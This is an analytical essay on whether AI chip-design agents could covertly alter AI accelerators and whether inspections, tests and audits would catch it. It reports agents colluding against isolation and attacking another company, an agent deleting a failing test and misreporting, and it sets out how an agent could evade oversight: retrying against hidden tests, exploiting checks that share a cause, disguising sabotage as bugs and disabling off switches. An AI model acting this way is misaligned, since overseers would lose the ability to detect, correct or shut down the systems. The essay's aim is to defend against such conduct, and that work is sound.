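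Scanners that leave the chip whole are commercially available, but their resolution is much lower. In August 2026 the Japanese company JFE Techno-Research began offering a scanning service with a best resolution of 0.40 micrometres, according to Mynavi News' *JFEテクノリサーチ、空間分解能0.40μmの3次元X線顕微鏡による非破壊解析サービスを開始* (2026). The company imaged an uncut CPU package about 40 millimetres square and could see connections up to 2 micrometres wide between the stacked chips inside. A buyer could use such a service to look for an extra chip in a package or a missing connection between chips, but it couldn't reveal an extra transistor. Fonseca and colleagues write that the industry still has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories.

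An inspector who knows where to look can scan only part of a chip. At Argonne, an AI agent steered an X-ray microscope by examining each image and deciding where to scan next, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026). The agent found the boundary between two regions of a chip, a search that can use up much of a visiting team's limited time at the synchrotron. The same approach could make targeted inspections faster, provided the AI choosing where to look had no part in designing the chip.

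### What an inspection programme would need

An inspection programme first needs a trusted layout. The design company could store a copy and its hash at sign-off. Most buyers of accelerators have never seen the layout and would need the designer's help. Dorschel and colleagues build their templates from images of the chip itself, so buyers might not need the foundry's confidential drawings of each cell, but they would still need to know which cell belongs in each place.

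Someone independent of the supplier should then choose the chips at random. One chip of each design version may be enough to find a common change, but a selective change in 1% of chips requires the sample of about 230 calculated earlier. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, the destroyed chips alone would cost $6.9 million, and a laboratory would need many years of microscope time to take them all apart fully. A more realistic plan is to measure every chip electrically and open only a few, including any that look unusual. However, a chip with a small addition may still look normal.

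People and equipment able to inspect the most advanced chips are also hard to find. Jalapeño is a 3-nanometre chip, whereas the images that Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed go down only to 28-nanometre chips. A modern transistor channel can be only 15 to 18 atoms wide, according to Technology Networks' *High-Resolution 3D Electron Microscopy Reveals "Mouse Bite" Defects in Semiconductors*. It reports that researchers at Cornell University can now image atomic defects inside such transistors. This helps to diagnose a suspect transistor but is far too detailed for surveying a whole chip. The researchers worked with TSMC, and an inspector who relied on a foundry in the same way would be getting help from the company under inspection.

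The financial cost is harder to estimate. Dorschel and colleagues say microscope inspection requires expensive equipment and long operator hours, but they don't give a price. They recommend starting with cheaper measures, such as protecting the layout file in transit, restricting who can edit it and removing look-alike cells. They would run electrical tests routinely, use microscopy for products that need more assurance, and add doping-sensitive microscopy only where the risk justified the extra cost.

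Governments have been interested in this problem for years. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded several programmes on trustworthy electronics. Krachenfels and colleagues say that the greatest efforts to detect malicious hardware are in fields such as defence, space and aviation. But Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had defined a formal process for ensuring that hardware was trustworthy across the supply chain. They also said there had been no reports of hardware trojans outside research, which makes the expense harder to justify.

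None of these studies reports that a buyer of AI accelerators routinely opens chips to look for tampering. A buyer might still do so, since a large cloud company could have good reasons to keep such a programme secret. A company that buys chips by the hundred thousand could easily afford to lose a handful, so the greater obstacle is probably access to a trusted layout and a capable, independent laboratory.

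## Whether the checks would fail together

None of the checks would catch every covert change, but a chip has to pass all of them. A sceptic can accept that each check has gaps and still expect covert steering to be discovered. The argument has four premises. A change that helps the AI must eventually have an effect. Many parties with different tools and motives could notice that effect. The AI can't test the change against all of them beforehand. Once somebody finds one covert change, everybody will start looking for more.

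People in hardware security and AI safety defend parts of this argument. Mike Borza of Synopsys came close to it when he said corrupted design tools had a "high probability" of being detected. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky lists "AI checks and balances" among his hopes for safe AI, suggesting that some AI systems could criticise and supervise others, and that the whole might be safe even if no single system was. On the other side, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that government agencies should treat AI models as possible insider threats, because the models have authorised access and might hide what they do with it. Karnofsky is writing about AI in general, and Pistillo and colleagues about government, so neither settles the question for chips.

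### A useful change must eventually have an effect

This premise is close to true by definition, but the effect may appear too late to help. A change that disables a chip's off switch has no effect until somebody tries to use the switch, so it is discovered only when it does harm. Other effects appear early, but only in places that few people examine. A chip that leaks information can still produce correct results, and favouring one customer may show up only in production records.

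Delay also has disadvantages for the AI. Data centres replace their accelerators after some years, so a change that stays dormant too long is scrapped with the chip. Companies replace AI models even faster. The model that made the change may be out of use by the time the change matters, and its successor may have no information about it or may not have the same goal. Any note the old model leaves for the new one is evidence. A dormant circuit can pass any test that relies on symptoms, but an equivalence checker or a microscope could still find it.

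### Many parties could notice it

The foundry wants a high yield, the buyer wants correct results, and university researchers build their reputations by finding flaws in well-known products. An AI system would struggle to influence all of them, and some would be glad to embarrass the chip's designer.

However, the sceptic's argument depends on the observations being independent, which having many observers doesn't guarantee. The foundry sees every layer of the chip but may not know what a given circuit is for. The buyer knows what the chip should compute but usually never sees the layout. Each could reasonably assume that somebody else has checked what it can't. Pistillo and colleagues note that some human insiders hid their actions for decades, and cite Robert Hanssen, a senior official at the FBI, which employed people to look for spies.

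### The AI can't rehearse against every check

A design agent learns from a simulator within minutes or hours whether a test has passed, but the first silicon arrives months later. The agent may never learn what a customer's replay test or a laboratory's microscope would reveal. It also can't quietly retry after a bad tape-out, because each attempt costs its employer a lot of money. Software attackers can often try thousands of times, so the slow feedback and limited retries give a chip's defenders an advantage.

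An AI system inside the design flow can see much of the testing. Synopsys says its new verification agent works from the specification, the design and existing tests, and handles everything from the test plan to debugging. Siemens says its agents will keep validating designs against a "golden test harness", a trusted set of tests, and will learn from every project.

This feedback can cause trouble without any intent to deceive. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) points out that two research systems, MAGE and ACE-RTL, improve their designs by default using the same testbench that later grades them. The finished design may fit the tests better than it fits the requirements. Nvidia and Siemens cite the ACE-RTL agent when they advertise the chip-coding ability of Nvidia's newest Nemotron model.

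The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a check catches 90% of covert changes, and an agent can revise its change and run the check again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N versions passes is

1 − 0.9^N,

which is 65% after 10 attempts and 88% after 20. The failed runs need not alarm anyone, since ordinary design work produces plenty of them. Real attempts are not independent, though. If engineers have written the right assertion and the solver can complete its search, it will reject every version that violates the assertion, however many times the agent tries. Retrying helps much more against simulation, which samples only some inputs, and against tools that look for suspicious patterns in code.

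The premise is most convincing for tests devised after tape-out and kept from the design agent. The design is finished by then, so the agent can't adapt the chip to them.

### One discovery leads to a search for more

If an AI system made ten separate changes, each with a 20% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one would be exposed is 89%. A confirmed case would also make people willing to spend more on checks. Buyers who had never opened a chip would open dozens, and designers would reread old RTL. Something similar happened after researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in how processors predict instructions, in 2018, and research groups were still finding related flaws six years later.

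This works well against a system that makes many changes, but a single change to the RTL goes into every chip of the design and might be all the AI needs. Somebody also has to recognise the first change found as tampering, and a malicious circuit could look the same as one added carelessly. After researchers reported a backdoor in an FPGA, Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* pointed out that a government might have had it inserted, or that somebody might have carelessly added it to help with testing.

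MIT Technology Review's *NSA's Own Hardware Backdoors May Still Be a Problem from Hell* (2013) concluded that there had been allegations against several governments but no publicly confirmed case of a hardware backdoor in use. Sisejkovic and colleagues found much the same a decade later. Perhaps nobody had planted one, or perhaps people had found some and blamed carelessness, which is usually the right explanation for an odd circuit.

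### What dependence does to the odds

The sceptic's argument depends on combining many imperfect checks. Suppose five checks each miss 30% of covert changes. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss a change is 0.3^5, or 0.24%.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a single shared cause, such as a corrupted reference, disables all five. If q is the chance of the shared cause, m is each check's miss rate and n is the number of checks, the joint miss rate is

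q + (1 − q) × m^n = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^5 ≈ 10.2%.

That is about 40 times as high as before, and slightly worse than two independent checks, which would miss 9%. The table shows what happens if the company then tries to lower the miss rate.

| Arrangement | Changes that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Five independent checks | 0.24% |
| Five checks with a 10% chance of a shared cause | 10.2% |
| The same, with five more checks exposed to the shared cause | 10.0% |
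| The same five, each improved to miss only 10% | 10.0% |
| The same five, with the shared cause reduced to a 1% chance | 1.2% |
| The same five, but the shared cause can't affect one of them | 3.2% |
| The same five, but the shared cause can't affect two of them | 1.1% |

Doubling the number of checks or making each one much better barely reduces the chance that all the checks miss, because neither makes the shared cause less likely. Protecting two of the original checks from the shared cause reduces that chance by nearly 90%.

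The checks can also fail together without a shared cause, because some changes are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose two-thirds of changes are easy to detect and one-third are hard, and each check misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each check still misses 30% overall. But even if the checks fail independently within each group, about 11% of changes escape all five. An AI system that knew which changes were hard to detect would choose one of those and escape all five checks 33% of the time.

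All these figures are invented, and a real company would find q very hard to estimate. It could more easily find out what its checks have in common.

### What the checks already share

The most obvious thing the checks share is the netlist. Layout-versus-schematic checking, the factory's scan patterns and the reruns of those patterns in data centres all depend on it. If a covert change was already in the RTL, all of these checks inherit it, so they certainly share a cause of failure.

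The design software is becoming another shared dependency. Rechecking a design with a rival vendor's tools provides a second solver, but perhaps not a second AI. Nvidia (2026) says that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all use its Nemotron models for their chip-design agents, and Cadence's *The Autonomous Chip to System Engineer Has Arrived* says the company's agents are built on Nvidia's toolkit. The two solvers would still work separately, but the same language model might set up both runs, decide which warnings to waive and write both summaries.

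*Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that all three vendors have also adopted OpenShell, Nvidia's software for confining agents. OpenShell supplies the access controls and audit trails that Siemens advertises, so a flaw in it could affect both what agents can do and the record of what they did, at customers of all three vendors.

Customers have alternatives. Cadence lets them run its ChipStack agent on other models, including OpenAI's. Burke, of the research firm Futurum, notes that Synopsys also offers some workflows on Microsoft's Discovery platform, which AMD is evaluating. Nemotron models are open, so outsiders can download and study them, but openness does not make two copies of the same model any more independent of each other.

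A third shared item is the software that interprets results after manufacture. PDF Solutions' *What is the Data Challenge in Semiconductor Manufacturing?* says that factories keep yield data, design diagnosis and equipment telemetry in separate systems, so engineers can't connect a process problem with its effect on yield. The company is combining these sources, and SemiWiki describes how language models will work across them. Synopsys sells a similar product, Silicon.da, which uses test measurements and on-chip monitors to flag unusual chips and find the causes automatically.

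Combining the data could well help catch covert steering. A slightly odd wafer, a slightly slow chip and a slightly high failure rate might each look harmless until someone notices that they all involve the same lot. But if a single AI model generates the tests, sorts the failures and reads the telemetry, all three checks share its blind spots. And if that model is the one steering production, engineers would have to notice the pattern without its help.

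### AI checking AI

A company might respond by having one AI system check another, but the results depend partly on how good the checking system's tests are. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that an AI-written testbench can run properly and pass a correct design, yet fail to reject incorrect ones. AutoBench, a system for writing testbenches, therefore comes with an evaluation that introduces deliberate errors into the RTL and records whether the testbench detects them. The survey also describes combining several testbenches so that one covers scenarios where another is unreliable, which helps if their weaknesses differ.

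The testing system can also work without access to the design. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a test generator that receives only the written specification, not the AI-written RTL or the reference design, so the RTL can't bias its tests. A test-writing agent that worked this way couldn't copy a covert addition from the design into the expected answers. But the paper's random tests last only 80 or 200 clock cycles, so they would rarely set off an unusual trigger.

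Two systems that read the same specification may also misread it in the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) examined 306 faulty AI-written designs. Larger models and training on chip code could reduce mistakes caused by insufficient knowledge of RTL, but misinterpreting the specification remained the main obstacle. These results predate current models, which probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

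Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had made them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

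*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ between each pair, averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance by

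(1 + 2ρ)/3.

This removes 53% of the variance at a correlation of 0.2, but only 15% at 0.77. None of these studies tested chip verification, where, unlike in forecasting, a solver or simulator can correct a model. They are still a good reason not to multiply two models' miss rates together as if the misses were independent.

Besides making the same honest mistakes, checkers might share a motive. If 1% of a company's engineers were dishonest and it assigned reviewers at random, a dishonest engineer would get a dishonest reviewer about 1% of the time, so both would be dishonest in about one review in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI model would covertly steer production, and the company uses one instance to design the chip and another to review it. The instances have the same weights and may well have the same disposition, so the chance that both are untrustworthy could be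 close to 1%. Assigning reviewers at random would do little to reduce that chance when every reviewer is a copy of the designer.

The instances may communicate even if they are run separately. In a July hacking test, OpenAI meant to isolate about 1,200 of its agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that these agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

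### Willingness and skill

The incident shows that current agents will sometimes abandon their assigned roles, cooperate without permission and attack somebody else's systems to do better on a task. A company therefore can't assume that its design agents would never try to deceive it. But those agents were trying to beat a test they were taking at the time. Steering chip production would usually mean giving up any immediate reward for a result that might take years, and the incident shows little about whether agents would do that. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that models that misbehave in adversarial tests won't necessarily do so in deployment.

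We can learn even less from the incident about an agent's skill. An agent breaking into a computer gets quick feedback and can try again. An agent altering a chip would need its change to pass sign-off, work in silicon, survive the factory's tests and still do something useful years later, and it would get little feedback along the way. The NYU Tandon finding that AI tools make hidden flaws easier to add is relevant to only one of those stages. It concerns a person who asks for help adding a flaw, and doesn't show that an agent could act alone and get its change past several companies.

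Skill is the easier of the two to measure in advance. A company could ask an agent in a closed laboratory to alter a test design in a specified way. The company would then run all its normal checks on the altered design. The agent's failure would be reassuring only if it had really tried, and the result would apply only to that model.

### Separations that would restore independence

The calculation above suggests that a company gains most by first protecting two or three checks thoroughly. It doesn't need to make every check independent of the design agent, which would take away much of the benefit of using the agent.

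For the design files, the best candidate for an independent check is the short list of assertions about critical functions suggested earlier, provided that people write them before the agent produces any RTL. A separate team should check the design against them. The team can use any vendor's solver, but it should read the raw output itself or use a model from a different developer to summarise it. For the finished chip, the best candidate is a set of tests that the buyer devises after tape-out and doesn't share with the designer.

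The checks need separate people as well as separate tools. An engineer whose deadline depends on waiving a warning shouldn't be the one who decides whether to waive it. Reviewers shouldn't all rely on the same AI assistant, because five people who read the same model's summary haven't made five independent checks. At least a few reviewers must be able to interpret a solver's report or a tester's log without help, a skill that companies could lose as AI agents take over the routine work.

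Separating data is harder, because engineers have good reasons to combine it. A reasonable compromise is to let an analysis system read data from every stage but change none of it, and to keep that system and its findings away from the design agent. The tester could also send a copy of its raw results straight to the chip's owner before any AI system sorts them. Audit logs should be kept on a computer where the agents and their runtime software can add new entries but not change or delete existing ones.

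The company should also limit the feedback an agent gets from protected tests. If a protected test catches 90% of covert changes, an agent with one attempt gets past it 10% of the time and an agent with two independent attempts gets past it 19% of the time, so the company should count attempts. It could tell the agent only whether the design passed or failed, and have a person review the changes between versions after a second failure. This will slow honest debugging, since an agent that doesn't know why its design failed will take longer to fix it. The company could reduce the delay by using protected tests only near the end of a project and giving the agent full feedback from its everyday tests.

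A company can also measure whether its checks are independent. Engineers could plant harmless changes in a copy of the design that will never go to a factory, and record which checks catch each one. If two independent checks each miss 30 of 100 planted changes, they should both miss the same nine or so. If they both miss the same 25, the second check adds very little. The design agent shouldn't choose the changes or know which copy contains them. The exercise would reveal the kinds of changes that both checks miss, but it wouldn't reveal an agent that handles planted changes honestly and conceals its own.

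## From an odd result to a finding and a remedy

Suppose an engineer running one of the independent checks sees a result that shouldn't be there. She has found an anomaly, but she hasn't yet shown that it came from covert steering. Chip makers and data centres deal with anomalies every day, and almost all come from bugs, dust or worn parts. To establish that this one came from covert steering, engineers have to reproduce it, rule out a software cause, find the physical cause, decide whether it was deliberate and trace it to a step in production. Meanwhile, managers have to decide whether to keep shipping the chips.

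### Working back to the cause

Engineers can do little with an error they cannot reproduce. Some hardware errors recur very rarely, as ByteDance found, so reproducing one may require the exact program, data, firmware and machine involved. An operator who reinstalls the software to get the machine running again can destroy that evidence within minutes.

To rule out software as the cause, engineers run the same program with older drivers and on a different model of chip. If the error appears only on the suspect hardware, they send a chip to its maker to find the faulty circuit. Few of Google's defective chips are sent to their makers, and the makers can't always reproduce the fault.

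Engineers can trace a change to its source more easily if the company has kept every version of its files. They look for the change in the RTL, the netlist, the layout and the mask data, and the earliest file that contains it shows where it entered. If that file is the RTL, they can search its history by repeatedly halving it, which takes only about ten comparisons for 1,000 versions. They can then see which person or agent session made the edit, unless someone has rewritten the history. If none of these files contains the change, it probably entered in the factory or during packaging, and the engineers will need another company's records.

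### Accident or sabotage

Suppose a fleet of 100,000 accelerators contains 100 units with accidental faults and 10 that somebody altered, and all 110 give wrong answers in the same way. If an engineer picks one of the faulty units at random, the probability that it is an altered one is

10 ÷ (100 + 10) ≈ 9%.

If she sends 11 of the 110 to a laboratory, there is a 67% chance that at least one is altered, but on average ten of the 11 will have ordinary defects.

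The 9% also holds only if somebody tampered with the fleet. If the company thinks there is only a 1% chance of that, the expected number of altered units falls from 10 to 0.1, and the probability that a given faulty unit is altered falls to about 0.1%. Engineers who treat every faulty chip as an accident will therefore nearly always be right.

Evidence changes these odds according to Bayes' rule:

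odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | deliberate) ÷ P(evidence | accident).

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a deliberate change explains the evidence than an accident does.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 9% | Probability, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |
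| 100,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

Wrong answers are about as likely from an accidental fault as from a deliberate one, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. If many chips have the same fault in the same spot, random dust didn't cause it, but a fault from a design bug or a flawed mask would also repeat across chips.

The pattern of affected customers can also mislead. Suppose ten chips are faulty, and all ten went to a customer who bought a fifth of all the chips. If the faults were independent, the chance of that would be 0.2^10, about one in 10 million. But if all ten came from a single production lot, and the factory sent each lot to one customer, the chance would be one in five. Investigators need the lot records before they can treat the pattern as evidence.

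An added circuit is much stronger evidence of deliberate tampering. Dust can't produce a working comparator that detects one rare value and then switches off memory protection. If the circuit is on the chip but not in the layout, an accident is very unlikely. If it is in the RTL, somebody may have added it for debugging and forgotten it, so investigators should ask whether any document mentions it and whether anyone admits to wanting it.

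*A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) lists intent first among the features that separate a backdoor from a flaw. It also warns of "bugdoors", deliberate weaknesses that look like ordinary mistakes. Their makers give up some stealth and flexibility in exchange for plausible deniability. The best evidence of intent may therefore be outside the chip, in signs of concealment. For example, an agent that removed a failing test and then reported that it had fixed the bug has at least left a false record, although language models also misdescribe their work by mistake.

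Investigators can restore the AI system's saved model, give it the same files and instructions, and see whether it makes the same edit again, which they couldn't do with a human suspect. If it usually does, even when told that reviewers will read that file, the edit is more likely to be a bad habit. If it makes the edit only when it has reason to think nobody will look, an honest mistake becomes much less plausible. The experiment fails if the model recognises it as a test, and it is impossible if the company has deleted that version of the model.

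Managers can stop shipments on weaker evidence than they would need to make an accusation. If a week's pause costs C and another week of shipping altered chips would do harm H, the pause is worthwhile when the probability of tampering exceeds C/H. For example, with invented figures of $50 million for C and $1 billion for H, the threshold is 5%.

### Intel's unstable processors

Intel's trouble with its 13th and 14th generation desktop processors shows how long these steps can take, even with an accidental fault that many customers notice. The two generations went on sale in October 2022 and October 2023. Some of the earliest complaints are in the comments under Intel's explanation of the fault, Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*. One customer built a computer in 2023 that crashed once or twice a week from the first day. He reinstalled the operating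 system and replaced the drive before he suspected the processor. Another returned his chip in January 2024. These accounts are unverified, but they resemble ByteDance's long searches for software bugs that turned out to be faulty GPUs.

People first blamed power settings. Limiting the processors' power draw seemed to help, but the instability returned, according to TweakTown's *Intel officially responds to 13th and 14th Gen CPU instability reports*. The game developer Alderon Games claimed that all the affected processors it tested failed within three to four months. A German hardware site reported that Intel had found the root cause, but Intel replied that it was still investigating, according to TweakTown's *Intel responds to root cause claims with instability issues*.

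On 22 July 2024, Intel said its analysis of returned processors had traced the problem to their microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, which was requesting too much voltage. Rossmann Group, a repair company, has kept a copy of the statement. In August, Intel released a patch that it later described as a "partial mitigation".

In September, Hannaford gave the full explanation. He wrote that high voltage and temperature were ageing a circuit that distributes the clock signal, which changed the shape of the clock pulses and made the system unstable. He listed four situations that could cause this. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended, so the first explanation had been partly right. One microcode algorithm let the fastest models keep running at high performance when they were hot, another requested high voltages too often and for too long, and other code requested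 high voltages even when the processor was nearly idle. Intel issued a new patch that covered all three code faults.

The case partly supports the sceptic. Customers exposed the fault without a laboratory, the chip's layout or access to the factory, and they kept complaining when the early remedies failed. Intel then examined returned chips and published a specific cause.

However, Intel had already qualified and sold two generations of these processors, and its July statement came 21 months after the first sales. The fault was also easy to notice because it crashed people's computers, which a quiet data leak would not have done. One customer's experience suggests that even a chip that makes gross errors can pass the wrong test. He reports that Intel's diagnostic tool passed his 24-core processor, although one core failed within 11 seconds when he tested the cores one at a time.

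Intel's statements give no sign that anyone caused the fault on purpose. But if somebody had written the voltage algorithm to wear the chips out, engineers examining the returned processors would have found the same ageing circuit and excessive voltage. They would have needed the history of the code to learn why the algorithm requested so much voltage.

The remedy was also incomplete, because lower voltage slows further ageing but doesn't repair a worn circuit. A customer whose processor had already degraded needed a new one. Several customers reported crashes after installing the patches, though other problems with their computers may have been the cause.

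### Two disputed accusations

In the Intel case, everybody eventually agreed that a fault existed. In two well-known accusations of tampering, the parties dispute even that.

The first concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Robertson and Riley (2018) reported in Bloomberg's *The Big Hack* that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had hired an outside company in 2015 to examine servers that Supermicro had assembled for a business Amazon was thinking of buying. They wrote that the testers found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that wasn't part of the boards' design. US investigators supposedly concluded that the chip opened a hidden way into networks and that someone had inserted it at subcontractors' factories in China. They also named Apple as a victim.

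Apple (2018) replied that it had investigated each time Bloomberg raised the claims and had found "absolutely no evidence" to support them. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* says that the company commissioned only one outside security report before the purchase, that the report identified no modified chips, and that Bloomberg had never seen it. AWS's account directly contradicts Bloomberg's, and publishing the report might have helped to resolve the conflict.

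Supermicro hired an investigations firm to test its boards. DatacenterDynamics, citing Reuters, names the firm as Nardello & Co. According to Supermicro's letter to customers, which SecurityWeek quotes, the firm tested a representative sample, including the type of board that Bloomberg had depicted, and found no malicious hardware. Those results are useful evidence against a change made to many boards but weaker evidence against one made only to selected boards. Supermicro also chose and paid the firm.

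Bloomberg stood by its story, according to Fortune (2018), and published a second one in 2021. Supermicro (2021) quoted the US National Security Agency as saying that it "cannot confirm that this incident" ever occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, found that the new story relied heavily on anonymous or secondhand sources, and asked why none of the alleged chips had appeared in public. Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) had similarly argued that if boards had been tampered with on a large scale, a photograph of the chip would already have appeared. This objection is strong for a separate part on a circuit board, which a camera can capture, but would be weaker for a few hundred extra transistors inside a processor. On the public evidence, the denials are more convincing than the accusation.

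The second dispute concerns Nvidia's H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). According to the regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. The statement cites no test of an H20. Even if its claims are accurate, they show that Nvidia could build these features but don't establish that the H20 has them.

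A summons is neither a finding nor a formal security review. Geopolitechs contrasts it with Micron, which failed such a review in 2023, less than two months after the review began. Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips contain no backdoors and give nobody a means of remote access or control. The company repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it also argued against proposals to require kill switches. Nvidia is in a good position to know which features it meant to include, but it has a commercial interest in denying backdoors. Covert steering would happen without the company's knowledge, so even an honest denial couldn't rule it out.

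Outside testing doesn't necessarily settle such a dispute, because both sides have to trust the tester. In January 2026, the US government required third-party testing in the United States, including security tests, before the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, could be exported, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Chinese officials reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through US territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. A laboratory that both governments could observe might reassure them, but only about the chips it tested.

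### What the lack of confirmed cases means

The strongest public case is probably the FPGA backdoor mentioned earlier. Cambridge researchers found it in the silicon of the ProASIC3, which has military and industrial uses. According to Sahu, they extracted the key by analysing the chip's emissions, and could then read its configuration, change other keys or permanently damage the chip. But he says it is unclear whether the manufacturer or somebody else in the supply chain added the function, so the researchers had found the physical cause without establishing who was responsible or why.

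Sahu describes a "striking lack" of publicly confirmed hardware backdoors and considers two explanations. Backdoors may be rare because inserting one is expensive and risky, and existing checks may stop the few that people attempt. Or they may exist and escape notice because they are well hidden or look like accidents. Companies that find one also have reasons to keep quiet, since the news would hurt sales and the flaw might be impossible to patch.

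A simple calculation shows why the record can't decide between the two. If attackers have planted N backdoors, and each has an independent probability c of public confirmation, the chance of no confirmed case is

(1 − c)^N.

With one backdoor and a 20% chance of confirmation, the chance of seeing none confirmed is 80%. With 20 backdoors and a 1% chance each, it is 82%. With 20 backdoors and a 20% chance each, it is about 1%. The empty record fits the first two cases almost equally well, so it is some evidence against many easily detected backdoors but very little against a few well-hidden ones. It is also weak evidence about AI systems, because agents that can edit a commercial chip design are so new.

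### How many chips are already installed

While the investigation continues, customers keep installing the chip. If shipments are steady,

chips installed = shipment rate × delay to discovery.

The table applies delays from earlier cases to an invented rate of 10,000 accelerators a week.

| Time of discovery | Delay after first shipment | Chips installed |
|---|---|---|
| During silicon debug | None | 0 |
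| When 40% of ByteDance's GPU faults came to light | About 1 year | 520,000 |
| When Intel identified the voltage problem | 21 months | 910,000 |
| When researchers found Intel's 2024 prediction flaw | About 3 years | 1.6 million |

If each accelerator and its share of the cooling and networking used 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt of data centres would hold about 500,000 accelerators. A one-year delay would then be long enough to fill those data centres with altered chips.

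If manufacture takes three months, another 130,000 chips are still in production when somebody orders a halt. A selective change affects fewer chips, but the owner has to treat them all as suspect until investigators can tell which ones are affected.

A factory that makes replacements at the original rate needs as long to replace the installed chips as it took to ship them. If altered chips shipped for 21 months before the discovery, replacing them would take another 21 months, after six months for a corrected design and the first new wafers. The last altered chip would therefore leave service 27 months after the discovery.

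### What people could still do

Until the replacements arrive, operators can isolate the machines from outside networks. This stops most leaks and blocks external triggers, but it won't stop a timer or correct a wrong result. The machines also can't serve customers over the internet while isolated.

Releasing a firmware patch is much faster than making a new chip. Intel could limit the damage to its processors with a patch because code controlled the voltage. Firmware might also switch off the part of a chip that contains a trojan, or prevent programs from producing the trigger. But firmware can't remove transistors, and in some designs it can't reach the affected circuit. People would also need to check the patch carefully if the suspected AI system had helped to write it.

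Older chips can take over the most sensitive work if the company hasn't scrapped them and they don't have the same change. They will rarely be able to do all of its work. If the suspect chips supplied 80% of the company's computing power, it would have to manage with the other 20%.

Only new hardware removes a trojan completely. If a small change to the metal layers can disconnect it, the foundry can keep most of the masks, and any wafers still waiting for those layers may be usable. A larger change requires a new set of masks. Either way, the engineers have to start from the last version of the design they can trust and keep the suspected system away from the correction.

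A late discovery can still preserve human control. Suppose an auditor finds the hidden memory override after a year of sales, but before anything has triggered it. The owner can isolate the machines, move sensitive work elsewhere and wait for replacements. This might cost billions, but people would still decide which chips run. They would need a way to turn the machines off that doesn't depend on the chips, such as a hand-operated circuit breaker.

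Control is harder to regain if the change to the chips has already taken effect. Operators can replace leaked encryption keys, but they can't take back a copy of an AI model that the altered chips have sent to someone else's servers, where it may keep running. If the change disabled the chips' own off switch and people found out in an emergency, whatever happened before they cut the power at the breaker might be irreversible.

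People can also lose control by depending on the altered chips, even if they find the change before it does any harm. If the chips run payments, hospitals and most of the company's engineering, managers may know exactly what is wrong and still feel unable to switch them off. Their position is worse if the suspected AI system also manages the data centre and tells them what a shutdown would break. A company could measure its dependence by periodically disconnecting some of its newest hardware for a day and having people record which services fail.
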